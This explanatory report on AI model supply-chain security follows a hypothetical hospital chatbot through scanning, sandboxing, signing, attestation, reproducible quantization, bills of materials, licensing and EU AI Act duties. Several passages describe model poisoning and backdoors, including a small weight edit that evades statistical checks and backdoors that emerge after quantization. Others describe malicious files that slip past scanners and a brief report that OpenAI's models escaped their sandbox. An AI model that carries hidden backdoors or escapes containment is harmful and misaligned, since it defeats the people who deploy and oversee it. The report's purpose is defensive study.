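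| Sandboxing | Most damage outside the sandbox, whatever caused it | Theft of anything inside it, flaws in its walls and commands that users copy out |

Scanning is the easiest defence for a hub to offer because it requires no action from users, but its coverage has large gaps. Hugging Face's antivirus scan checks only files under 2 gigabytes, according to KIberblick, so it would skip the hospital's 4.5-gigabyte file. One of Mir2k's two hidden programs was also compressed, which removes the byte patterns that antivirus software looks for. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that no antivirus or pickle scanner flagged the files while they were online.

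Pickle scanners have also missed malicious pickle files. heise online's *Hugging Face: Malicious ML models uncovered on development platform* describes two malicious models that none of the hub's scanners flagged, apparently because one scanner did not recognize the file as a pickle. The AI agent that JFrog caught avoided pickle scanning with its second model, which contained only custom code and no weights, and triggered no warning.

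Stricter defaults protect people who have never heard of pickle. Nguyen and colleagues found that many AI libraries rely on the same few functions to download and load models, so a stricter default in one function can protect users of several libraries. They also want those functions to warn users who request a flagged model. Today the warning appears on the model's web page, so users don't see it when a program downloads the model by name.

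Sandboxing means running software in an environment with little access to anything else. It is the best protection against new attacks because it works even when nobody recognizes them. But a sandbox needs some openings to be useful, and OpenAI's models escaped through the openings in theirs. A sandbox also can't help when a person takes something harmful out of it, as Mir2k's victims would have done by copying a command from the chat to their own computers.

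The hospital can combine these defences with little effort. Its chatbot needs no custom Python code, internet access or permission to run commands. Someone can read the chat template, which is usually short enough to print, and set the program to use the reviewed copy instead of the one in the file. If the hospital also records the file's hash, it can detect whether a later download has changed, as Mir2k's files did.

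## What signing and rebuilding a model can prove

The hospital might want to establish four things about its 4-bit file, each of which needs a different kind of evidence: that nobody has altered it, that the volunteer published it, that the volunteer made it from the university group's chatbot in the way the model card describes, and that it answers patients safely.

| Evidence | Nobody altered the file | This party published it | This process made it | It behaves well |
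|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching hash | Yes, if the original hash comes from a trustworthy place | No | No | No |
| Valid signature | Yes, since the signing | Yes, unless someone stole the key or account | No | No |
| Attestation | Yes, for the files it lists | Identifies only who made the statement | Only if the signer is trustworthy | Can record a test result, on the signer's word |
| Exact rebuild | Yes, if the rebuilder is honest | No | Yes, from the stated inputs | No |

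A signature shows who made a claim but doesn't prove that the claim is true. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), covers claims about a model's contents, origin and properties, and ends each one with "as attested by identity A". Users first have to decide whether they trust A. If a claim turns out to be false, they know who made it and can stop trusting them.

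### Signing a model step by step

A model usually consists of several files, and signing each one separately would give users many signatures to check. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that needs only one. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). With the public log that many signers also use, the procedure has four steps:

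1. A program computes a hash of each file in the model's folder, such as the weights, settings, tokenizer and chat template.
2. It writes the file names and hashes in a list.
3. The publisher signs the list. The list and signature go into a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
4. The publisher enters the signature in the log.

To check the model, a user's program verifies the signature on the list, hashes the files again and compares the results with the hashes in the list. The comparison fails if anyone has changed a listed file, and the signature check fails if anyone has changed the list.

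Publishers have traditionally signed with a secret key that they must keep safe for years, and a thief who gets the key can sign anything. OMS allows such keys, but it also works with Sigstore, a signing service that doesn't require long-lived keys. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. The volunteer would log in with an existing account, such as one from Google or Microsoft, and the volunteer's computer would create a new public key and a matching secret key. Sigstore would issue a certificate that links the public key to the account and typically expires after ten minutes. The computer would sign the list with the secret key, send the signature and certificate to Sigstore's log, and never need that key again.

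Anyone can read the log, and nobody can change or remove an entry without being detected. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains, which depends on every entry. Proving that an entry is in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes, one for each round of pairing.

The log lets publishers find signatures that someone else made in their name, and it lets users check that they received the same version as everyone else. It does not stop anyone from signing a bad model. Websites' security certificates have had similar logs since attackers broke into DigiNotar, which issued such certificates, in 2011. The protection depends on publishers checking the log, which a hobbyist may never do.

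Nearly all the work of signing is hashing. On a large server, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed the 30 gigabytes of files in the Llama 3.1 8B repository in 1.5 seconds. The 2.3 terabytes of Llama 3.1 405B took 32 minutes, largely because they did not fit in the server's memory. Ordinary methods that read a file from start to finish are slower. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report that these take up to 26 seconds for a model with 1.6 billion weights. They moved the hashing onto the graphics chip, which made it up to 269 times faster, so that a company could check a model every time it loads. The hospital loads only one file of 4.5 gigabytes, so the slow method is fast enough.

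### What a valid signature leaves open

Mir2k, the account that hid Windows programs in its model files, could have signed those files, and the signatures would have passed every check. A signature is useful only to someone who already knows which account to expect, so the hospital would need to learn the volunteer's account name from somewhere other than the download page.

Stolen accounts are another problem. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face. A thief with a token could upload a model in the victim's name but could not sign it with the victim's Google account. Meiklejohn and colleagues also suggest that hubs could vouch for publishers' identities, which would make signing almost effortless. But a thief who took over a hub account might then be able to both upload a model and sign it.

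A signature also proves nothing about what happened before the signing. In 2024 ByteDance reportedly fired an intern for interfering with a training run. If the company had signed the resulting model, the signature would still have been valid. CoSAI recommends signing once at the end of training and again at publication, to give insiders less opportunity to tamper with the model in between.

Old signatures also stay valid, so if the volunteer replaced a faulty file, an attacker could still offer the hospital the faulty one with its genuine signature. Recording the hash of the exact version prevents this, so it makes sense to check both the hash and the signature. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that Sigstore's log shows who signed a file but not which site distributed it. That matters little for a model file, because a file with the right hash is the same wherever it came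 from.

The easiest gap to close is a signature that doesn't cover all of a model's files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and keep editing the templates and settings. An attacker can then add an instruction to the chat template while the signature on the weights remains valid. This attack fails if the publisher signs the whole folder and the user checks the signature when running the model, but the paper reports that this practice is rare on open hubs.

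The hospital's GGUF file contains both the template and the weights, so one hash covers both. A safetensors model has a separate template file, which needs its own line in the list. The checking program should also reject any file in the folder that isn't on the list. Otherwise an attacker could add a Python script without changing anything the publisher had signed.

### Who signs and who checks

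Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to CoSAI. Kaggle, a data-science site that also hosts models, has integrated Sigstore signing, according to *Mihai Maruseac*, a DevConf speaker page. On Hugging Face, fewer than 2% of models used the site's older signing option, in which publishers manage their own keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues take that figure from studies published in 2023 and 2024, before OMS existed, so it is weak evidence of how many publishers sign today.

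The Java package registry Maven Central requires signatures. PyPI, the Python registry, made them optional, and few developers used them. Many of the signatures on PyPI could not be verified, and it dropped the feature in 2023. Meiklejohn and colleagues want model hubs to sign models by default during upload, so that signing doesn't depend on publishers choosing to do it.

Signatures also protect users only if someone checks them. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, examined KServe, a widely used system for running models on clusters of servers. KServe runs the models it fetches from a hub or storage service without verifying them. Kliukovkin, who contributes to KServe, has proposed that it refuse any model with the wrong hash or signature. In tests, hashing the files during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while hashing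 them in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. The proposal was still under review in July 2026. Under it, KServe would check the files only once, at the start, so another program with access to them could change them afterwards.

### Attestations and models with several parents

An attestation is a signed statement that someone carried out a given step on given inputs. The volunteer could attest that a certain version of a quantization program turned the university group's chatbot into the 4-bit file, giving the hash of each. Ordinary software already has two standards for such statements. in-toto is a format for signed statements about the steps in making a product. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a statement about a build should contain and grades how well developers protect the build. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*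 (2026), a SLSA record covers the builder, the instructions and settings, and the hashes of the dependencies.

SLSA and in-toto can both record a model with several parents, such as a merged model or a student that learned from both a teacher and a dataset. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that neither standard can represent the ancestry of AI models, because both assume that every product has one parent. But ordinary programs have many inputs too, and SLSA lists them under "resolved dependencies". In-toto can carry the same list, because SLSA records are in-toto statements. Someone who merged three chatbots could list all three with their hashes and put the proportions under the settings. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the list could also include the calibration data for quantization, meaning the statistics computed from sample text.

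Cesarano and Monperrus make a stronger argument about what such records would mean. Neither standard requires a publisher to say which input was the parent, which was a teacher and which was only calibration data. Two people could therefore describe the same merge differently, and software could not reliably build a family tree from their records. Liu and Tsai want an agreed template for quantization with named, compulsory entries. A similar template for merging and distillation would fix much of the problem without a new format.

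Their other objection is that the standards assume anyone can repeat the steps. A record can describe a training run that nobody can repeat, but nobody can then check the record by rerunning the training. An attacker who controlled the university group's training server could poison the chatbot and have the server sign a normal-looking statement, so the hospital would still have to trust the server.

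### Atlas

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, present a system from Intel that relies on the processor for some of this trust. It uses a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change what runs there. The hardware can also sign a statement of which software is running in it. Suppose the university group rents a server from a cloud company and wants to prove what the server did:

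1. Atlas hashes the base model, the 100,000 exchanges and the training program, and compares the hashes with known good values in a log. It also checks the inputs' own attestations.
2. The training program runs inside the protected environment while Atlas records the settings and changes to the weights.
3. Atlas hashes the finished chatbot and signs the whole record with a key created by the protected environment.
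4. The record includes a hash of each input's attestation, which links it to the records of all the chatbot's parents.
5. Atlas adds the record to a log built on Sigstore's.

The hospital could follow these links back as far as the records go. It could check that the group used a dataset with a particular hash, without seeing any patient's question.

Spoczynski and colleagues ran what they describe as preliminary tests of Atlas on the fine-tuning of two models, the language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. Atlas added less than 8% to the training time, which would add less than 80 cents to the university group's $10 run. The prototype used Intel's protection for ordinary processors. Support for attesting graphics chips, which do most of the computation in training large models, was still a problem. The study did not cover physical attacks on the hardware. Cesarano and Monperrus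 judged in 2026 that hardware attestation did not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs.

Atlas also cannot fix a bad input. If one of the doctors on the advice site was an impostor, the record would still contain the correct hash of a dataset that includes the impostor's answers. A dishonest developer could also do some of the work elsewhere and bring in the result as a new input. The log would then lack that input's history, and the hospital should treat the gap as a warning.

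### Why training rarely repeats exactly

The strongest check of a training run would be to repeat it and get the same file. But even when two runs follow the same procedure on the same machines, they normally produce different weights, partly because computers round after each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000.4, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 1,000. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001.

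A graphics chip does thousands of such calculations at once, and their order can vary from run to run. A different order slightly changes the weights, which changes the next adjustment, and so on over millions of adjustments. Developers can force a fixed order, which usually slows training, but the result may still change with a different chip or software version. A mismatch between two runs is therefore not evidence of tampering.

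One alternative is to repeat the training run several times and check whether the published model falls within the normal range of results. Twenty repeats of the university group's run would cost $200 and could reveal that the group had used a very different dataset or skipped most of the training. They would probably not reveal a backdoor, since poisoned models can score as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. Each repeat of the run for the company's base model would cost $1 million.

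Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud have proposed proofs of training, in which a developer gives a checker a record of the run detailed enough to verify that it used the stated data and method. The checker also needs the whole dataset, so the method can't be used when the data must stay private. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, could remove the need to share the data. But in 2025 Meiklejohn and colleagues knew of no zero-knowledge system that had been shown to do this for large models at a reasonable cost.

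Under a more modest proposal, a company would publish a short code computed from its entire dataset. The company could then prove whether a particular document was in the dataset without revealing any others. The proof uses values that only the company can compute but anyone can verify, so outsiders could not test guesses about private records, whereas they could with a list of ordinary hashes. However, the code would not prove that the company trained on that dataset and nothing else, and a slightly edited copy of a document would count as a different document.

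Fully open models such as Pythia and OLMo allow more direct checks because their developers publish the data, the training code and copies of the weights saved during training. Outsiders can search the data for a suspicious document or repeat a short stretch of training between two saved copies, though the result will usually match the later copy only approximately. They can also catch mistakes in the documentation, as Kuditipudi and colleagues apparently did with one Pythia model.

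Cesarano and Monperrus suggest using exact checks for steps that can be made to repeat exactly, such as cleaning data, converting files and quantizing, and relying on attestation only for training.

### Rebuilding a quantized file

Quantization looks like a good candidate for an exact rebuild because it takes little compute and involves no training. Rebuilding this step also matters more to most users than a signature on the original model, since they run the quantized file. The volunteer could sign the 4-bit file, but a dishonest volunteer could also sign a file with a backdoor. To show that the file came from the university group's chatbot, someone has to quantize the chatbot again and compare the results.

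Liu and Tsai write a quantized file as

*Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*)

where *T* is the quantization process and the letters in brackets are everything that can affect the result.

| Symbol | Meaning | What Liu and Tsai found |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | The full-precision weights | In one test, they reproduced a publisher's converted copy exactly from the original developer's files |
| *θ* | The recipe, meaning how many bits each table of weights gets | The name on the model card was often not enough |
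| *C* | Calibration data, computed by running sample text through the model | They could not recompute it exactly, so the publisher has to supply it |
| *M* | Tokenizer, chat template and other metadata | They took these from the published file |
| *E* | The environment, meaning the program's version, the type of processor and the settings used to compile the program | No repository recorded it fully |

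An August 2026 survey covered the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, except two that contained no weights. It examined one file from each of the remaining 198, reading only the first few megabytes, where the format keeps its metadata. None of the repositories recorded enough to rebuild the file exactly. The weights and calibration data were available for 148 (75%), though that figure may be too high because the survey accepted the parent model's weights for some fine-tuned models. Nineteen model cards gave the version of llama.cpp, the program that quantized the file. None gave all three of the compiler, the processor type and the arithmetic settings.

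The score of zero is partly a result of the test's design, because GGUF has no field for the environment. The files may still be possible to rebuild, since someone can guess the environment. If the rebuilt file matches the original, the guess needs no further support. Liu and Tsai estimate that at least three of the 198 files could be rebuilt this way, and they did not try most of the others.

### The two missing settings

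A closer test covered eight files from four repositories, all by a publisher who discloses more than most. The information on the model cards was enough to rebuild only one of the eight exactly. Two missing settings explained most of the failures.

An exact rebuild depended partly on the recipe, which sets the precision of each table. A label such as "Q4_K_M" suggests a 4-bit file, but the publisher had kept some tables at higher precision. For one small Qwen model, following the label on an x86 processor, the kind in most PCs and servers, reproduced 260 of 335 tables. All 335 matched once Liu and Tsai copied the recipe from the published file. They also rebuilt the other versions of this model, 23 in all, and each matched only with the recipe.

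The other setting controls how a processor calculates *a* × *b* + *c*. Some processors multiply, round, add and round again, while others round only at the end. Suppose a processor keeps two digits and calculates 1.2 × 1.2 + 0.02. Rounding the product, 1.44, to 1.4 before adding gives 1.42, which rounds to 1.4. Rounding only at the end gives 1.46, which rounds to 1.5. The quantization program tries many possible scales for each block of weights, and a small rounding difference can make it choose another scale and store different numbers.

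With both settings right, seven of the eight files matched exactly on x86 machines. The arithmetic setting was already right by default on those machines, so only the recipe mattered. On ARM processors, the kind in Apple's recent computers, both settings mattered and five files matched. Two of the three files that failed on ARM differed in only one table each, where blocks of zeros had different codes with the same meaning. The third file also failed on x86. The publisher had made it with an older version of llama.cpp, which adapts to the exact processor it is compiled on, and none of the six set-ups that Liu and Tsai tried reproduced it.

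The calibration data was another obstacle to rebuilding. Recomputing it for one model from the same text and program version reproduced none of its 186 entries exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%, yet using the new values changed 141 of the 335 tables in the quantized file. A publisher who wants others to be able to rebuild a file therefore has to publish the calibration data itself, along with its hash.

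### Debian and the cost of a fix

Debian, a free operating system made up of thousands of packages, has spent a decade making its packages reproducible. In its tests, over 96% are now byte-for-byte identical when built twice under deliberately varied conditions. This figure and the 0 of 198 measure different things. Debian's tests count packages that rebuild successfully, while Liu and Tsai counted repositories that recorded everything a rebuilder needs. Seven of eight is a closer comparison, although eight files from one careful publisher are a small and favourable sample.

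Much of what varied in Debian's packages was incidental, such as the time of the build, and developers could standardize it, but in the quantized files the weights themselves differed. When Liu and Tsai turned off the combined multiply-and-add, all four types of quantized file they tested matched across x86 and ARM. One 4-bit model became 0.06% worse at predicting text, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A developer proposed the change to llama.cpp in July 2026, but the project had not adopted it by September.

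They recommend that whoever quantizes a model sign a list of all five inputs. Independent rebuilders could then repeat the work and publish, in a log like Sigstore's, whether their files matched. The hospital could read the results without rebuilding anything itself. One honest rebuilder would be enough to expose a dishonest volunteer.

### Why a near match is not enough

If a rebuilt model doesn't exactly match the published one, the rebuilder has to decide whether the differences look like ordinary variation or tampering. Changing only the arithmetic setting altered 0.22% of the weights in a 1.5-billion-weight model, mostly by tiny amounts. Liu and Tsai tried three statistical tests for telling the two apart. The tests detected large numbers of random changes, but about two million small changes could still pass as ordinary variation if the rebuilder did not know the publisher's environment.

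An attacker who chooses the changes carefully needs to make far fewer of them. Liu and Tsai altered the weights for a single token, keeping each change small enough to pass all three tests. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried.

Checking random parts of the file has a similar weakness. If the volunteer altered 1% of the blocks in the hospital's file, a checker who rebuilds one block at random has a 99% chance of missing the changes. The chance that 300 such checks all miss them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

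That is very little work, but the number of checks grows quickly as the tampering gets rarer. For a 95% chance of finding an altered block, a checker needs about three times the total number of blocks divided by the number altered. A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks, so if 100 of them were altered, the checker would need about 810,000 checks. The single-token attack changed around six blocks out of six million, and 300 random checks would have about a 0.03% chance of finding one of them. The checker also needs the original weights. If the original file has only one hash, the checker has to download all of it, and then it is simpler to rebuild the whole file.

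### A base model that was harmful from the start

Suppose the company's base model had a backdoor that survived the university group's fine-tuning. An honest volunteer would still quantize the chatbot correctly, every rebuilder would get the same file, and the log would contain only matches. A matching rebuild shows that the 4-bit file was correctly made from the chatbot, but the file would still inherit the chatbot's flaws.

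Some backdoors appear only after quantization, as Dardini and colleagues showed, so the fault might not be visible in the original. Rebuilding such a file would only confirm that the volunteer had followed the recipe. A rebuild would also fail to detect calibration data chosen with bad intent. Backdoors of this kind may be hard to create, since Liu and Tsai ran the published code for one such attack, *Mind the Gap*, on a small model and did not get a working version.

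A match still helps someone investigate a fault. If the hospital's chatbot gave dangerous advice and the file matched an independent rebuild, the hospital could rule out secret changes by the volunteer during quantization and look at the inputs to that step instead. Parentage tests could help it work out which earlier model to examine.

Evidence about a model's behaviour has to come from testing, and a signature can make test results easier to rely on. CoSAI's format lets a tester sign a statement that a file with a given hash reached a given score. If the university group signed such a statement for its full-precision chatbot, the hospital could see from the hash that the tested file was different from the one it runs, and ask for the tests to be repeated on the 4-bit copy.

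## Bills of materials, licences and legal responsibility along the chain

An attestation covers one step or one test, so the hospital would need many of them to see everything that went into its chatbot. A bill of materials puts that information in one list that software can search. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began with ordinary software and now also have entries for models and datasets.

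### The hospital's list

CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* gives a sample list for an invented text-to-speech model. A similar list for the hospital's 4-bit file might look like this:

| Entry | What the hospital would find there |
|---|---|
| Identity | The file's name, version, publisher and hash |
| Ancestors | The university group's chatbot, with a link to its own list, which names the company's base model |
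| Datasets | The 100,000 exchanges, with their sources and a hash |
| Test results | Scores on named tests, with margins of error |
| Limitations | For example, "not tested on questions about children" |
| Software | The program that runs the file, and its packages |
| Licences | The terms for each item above |

SPDX holds much the same information but stores each item separately and links the items with labels such as "trained on". The AI profile in SPDX 3.0 requires exactly one declared and one concluded licence for each AI package. The declared licence is the one the publisher states, and the concluded licence is the one the list's author believes applies. Suppose the volunteer labelled the 4-bit file Apache-2.0, which allows almost any use, although the company's licence bans certain uses in every copy of its model. A careful author would enter Apache-2.0 as declared and the company's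 licence as concluded, and the hospital could see the conflict.

### What the list leaves out

During the search for Log4j, a firm with an accurate list could have looked up the package's version to see whether it had the flaw. The hospital could use its list in the same way to learn whether its chatbot descends from a faulty base model. But a fault in the weights can fade, persist or get worse in a derived model, so the hospital would still have to test the chatbot.

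A reader can learn little from the list about how a model behaves. Suppose the university group trained two chatbots with the same settings, and an attacker slipped 250 poisoned exchanges into the data for one of them. The two lists could be identical except for the hashes. Even the test results might match, because poisoned models often score as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, argue for wider use of these lists but accept that a list "cannot fully capture the state or behavior" of a system at a given moment. One reason is that many AI systems draw on outside documents, use tools and respond to feedback while they run. If someone edits the hospital's treatment guidelines, the chatbot may answer differently the same day, even though no model on the list has changed.

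Users can also conclude less from a missing entry in a model's bill of materials than from one in a software bill. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency and 17 partner agencies, says that users should be able to rule out a flaw if the list doesn't include the affected component. They can do this with a complete list of packages, but not with a list for the company's base model, because nobody can list all the models whose text ended up in its web crawl.

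### Official guidance in 2026

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first detailed guidance on bills of materials for AI. It lists 50 pieces of information in seven groups: the bill of materials itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. These include a hash of each model and dataset, and an account of how the data was collected or generated. However, a model's parent is recorded in a general description, along with the model's abilities and weaknesses, and it would be difficult for software to build a family tree from such text. A more general field can record that one piece of software derives from another.

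The guidance says its minimum elements "are not mandatory". Friedman and Leiserson object that optional elements can't set a minimum, and that some entries, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. They propose a shorter list of basic facts, including a model's name, version, hash, licence and parent. They expect the origin of the training data to stay blank for many of the most widely used models, because the makers treat it as a trade secret. They would still keep the entry and mark it as a known unknown.

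In July, CISA and its partners made a similar rule for all software: the author of a list should say whether a missing fact is unknown or withheld. The difference would matter to the hospital, because it can press a company to disclose a withheld fact, but a volunteer who doesn't know the fact can't help. However, the July document adds no entries specific to AI, and it lets authors leave out files that aren't code. Read literally, that exemption could cover a file of weights, although the document elsewhere counts AI systems as components.

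The law requires some of the information found in a bill of materials for AI, but not the bill of materials itself. The EU AI Act requires technical documentation for some systems and models, and the G7 guidance could help companies meet at least some of those duties, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to produce an ordinary software bill of materials.

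Friedman and Leiserson suggest that governments and large customers could require suppliers to track their models and datasets and answer questions about them, even before anyone agrees on a format. The payment card industry already requires an inventory of software components in this way. They acknowledge that customers would have to trust the supplier's account of records they never see.

### How many models could fill in the list

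For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to make CycloneDX bills of materials for 97,940 models, nearly all those on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads. Every list contained all the required entries, but those entries mainly identify the model and the format, and a tool can fill them in for almost any upload. Entries about limitations, safety risks and intended use were often missing. The models studied were among the most downloaded 3% or so of the 2.9 million on the site, so lists for the rest are probably less complete.

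The biggest gap in model documentation is training data. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face name their training datasets in machine-readable form, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026). Licence labels are more common. In July 2024 Stalnaker and colleagues found them on 37.8% of models and 27.6% of datasets, though the share of models falls to 35% if labels that say only "other" or "unknown" are excluded.

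Popular models are more likely to have a licence. Chen and colleagues, who also mapped Hugging Face, found that 28.3% of the popular text models they audited had none. The hub-wide figure includes many beginners' exercises that nobody is likely to reuse. In the 2024 data, for example, 5,660 models shared the name of one exercise about landing a simulated spacecraft.

A model without a licence label occasionally has a licence stated elsewhere. Stalnaker and colleagues checked the 100 most downloaded models without a label and found a licence for 16 of them, most often on a linked GitHub page. A user who wanted permission to use one of the other 84 would have had to write to its owner.

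### How licence terms should pass to a derived model

A licence is a rights holder's permission to copy, change or share a work, usually with conditions. The conditions apply to a derived model only if the licence extends them to such models, so the university group had to read the base model's licence before it published the chatbot.

Permissive licences, such as Apache-2.0 and MIT, let people choose their own terms for their changes as long as they pass on the original licence text and copyright notices. Copyleft and share-alike licences require people who share a modified version to use the same or compatible terms. Non-commercial licences forbid business use.

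Licences written for models often add limits on use, such as a ban on surveillance. Meta's Llama 3 licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. It also requires anyone who shares a derived model to pass on the licence and begin the model's name with "Llama 3".

Someone who shares a merged model has to satisfy the licences of all its parents, which may be impossible. If one parent's licence requires that anyone be allowed to sell derived models and another's forbids commercial use, no licence for the merged model can satisfy both.

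Distillation is different because the student contains no copy of the teacher's weights, so any restriction is more likely to come from a contract. Providers of commercial models often forbid customers to train competing models on the answers they buy. If the university group broke such a term, the provider could complain to the group, but the hospital never agreed to the term.

Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights at all and whether a model counts as a modified version of its training data. Stalnaker and colleagues therefore write of licence "differences" between parent and child models rather than incompatibilities.

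### A missing label and a broken licence

A label can be wrong when nobody has broken a licence, and a correct label can hide a breach. Suppose the volunteer publishes a quantized or modified copy of somebody else's model:

| What the volunteer does | The label | The terms |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the licence field blank but includes the required licence file | Missing | Kept |
| Gives their own changes to an Apache-2.0 model a new licence, and keeps the original notices | Changed | Kept |
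| Labels the copy Apache-2.0 although the parent's licence must stay with every copy | Wrong | Probably broken |
| Labels an Apache-2.0 model correctly but leaves out the licence text | Correct | Broken |
| Puts an MIT label on a model that never had a licence | Baseless | No terms to keep, and no permission to copy |

The fourth case is very common. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 4.2% of models and 3.5% of datasets with permissive labels included the full licence text, compared with 91.9% of applications. Few rights holders will sue over a missing copy of a text that anyone can find in seconds, but the omission is still a breach, and it can't be detected by counting labels.

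Books3 is an example of the last case. It contained 196,640 books from a pirate library and circulated under an MIT label, although the rights holders had never given permission. Jewitt and colleagues connect it with *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which the court held that training on the books was fair use but that obtaining and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Anthropic had obtained the copies itself, so the case does not settle what would happen to a hospital several steps down the chain that had never held any of the books.

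### Licences that loosen along the way

The most direct evidence about derived models comes from fine-tunes, which contain an altered copy of their parent's weights. Laufer and colleagues ordered licences from those that tend to belong to parents to those that tend to belong to children. Restrictive and commercial licences, such as Llama 3's, tended to come before permissive or copyleft ones, such as Apache-2.0. Changing the licence from Llama 3 to Apache-2.0 probably breaks Meta's terms, which require the licence to be passed on with the model.

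Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for open source outweighs the pressure to comply. Some developers may instead have left a tool's default licence in place, since software writes many of the pages for derived models. A rights holder would have the same complaint in both cases, but a better default would be an easy fix for licences that developers never changed.

Licences don't change often within a typical chain. Stalnaker and colleagues followed 53,151 chains with an average of 6.2 models each and found an average of 1.9 different licences per chain, counting "none declared" as a licence. In many chains, therefore, the only difference may be that some models have no declared licence.

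Jewitt and colleagues studied a longer route, from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that uses the model. They call it licence laundering when a licence appears where the source had none, or when one type of licence replaces another. Of 232,270 such routes, 62.3% included at least one item with no declared licence. Among the routes with a known licence at every stage, 37.5% lost at least one type of licence.

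These figures count routes, so a few popular items can account for a large share of them. The text-matching model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 21 listed training datasets, nine of them without a licence, and 1,656 applications use it. If every combination counts, this model accounts for 34,776 routes, or 15% of the total. The 62.3% is therefore not the share of models or applications with a problem. Jewitt and colleagues found that a tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model acquired a licence that its dataset lacked.

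In their study, permissive licences survived from dataset to application on 95.1% of routes, while every other type with conditions survived on less than 7%. Most applications have permissive licences, so a dataset's permissive licence will usually match the application's even if the developer never looked at it. The high figure therefore doesn't show that developers comply with permissive licences, and the missing licence texts suggest that they often don't.

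The low figures also don't measure breaches, because a licence on an application normally covers the application's own code. If the program downloads a model when it starts, the developer can put that code under MIT without relicensing the model. Of the 321 licensed applications that use StarCoder, a model for writing code, 314 don't carry its model licence. Some of them may still tell users about its restrictions, which still apply to people who use the model. An earlier audit by the same group, Jewitt, Li and colleagues' *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), found that 35.5% of steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones, and the same doubt applies to that figure.

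People downstream may never learn about a licence restriction. Someone who builds a paid service on an MIT-labelled application may not know that the licence of the model inside it forbids commercial use. They could find the restriction in a bill of materials that listed each component's licence separately, whether or not the application's developer had broken any terms.

### What the EU AI Act asks of a model's provider

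The EU AI Act places its main duties for models on the provider, the person or company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market. As a rough test, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The company's base model took about 7 × 10²³ operations to train, so it qualifies.

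A provider has four basic duties:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give businesses that build on the model the information they need
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

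Open models outside that group are exempt from the first two duties. The exemption helps the company but leaves the university group with less information. To qualify, a model needs a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The guidelines exclude licences that ban commercial use or limit the number of users, so Llama 3's licence would not qualify.

The summary of training data follows a Commission template. Providers name the large public datasets they used and the websites that supplied the most text or images, and say whether they trained on customers' data or on other models' output. A developer who trained on LAION-5B would have to name it. The summary doesn't list individual documents, so it wouldn't help anyone find 250 poisoned pages.

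These duties began on August 2, 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk uses, but left the four basic duties in place.

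### Testing the one-third rule

Under the July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. For the company's base model, the threshold would be 2.4 × 10²³ operations, which would cost about $330,000 at the prices used for the hospital's case.

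A modifier who neither knows nor can estimate how much computation went into the original model has to use a substitute threshold. For an ordinary general-purpose model, this is a third of 10²³ operations, which would cost about $46,000 at the same prices. The university group's threshold would therefore be one-seventh as high if the company kept its figure secret.

| Modification | Share of the original computation | Does the modifier become a provider? |
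|---|---|---|
| The university group's $10 fine-tune | 0.001% | No |
| Five modifications in a row by five different people | 10% each, 50% in total | None of them does |
| The same five modifications by one company | 50% | Probably, if they count as one modification |
| A $10 fine-tune that removes refusals | 0.001% | No |
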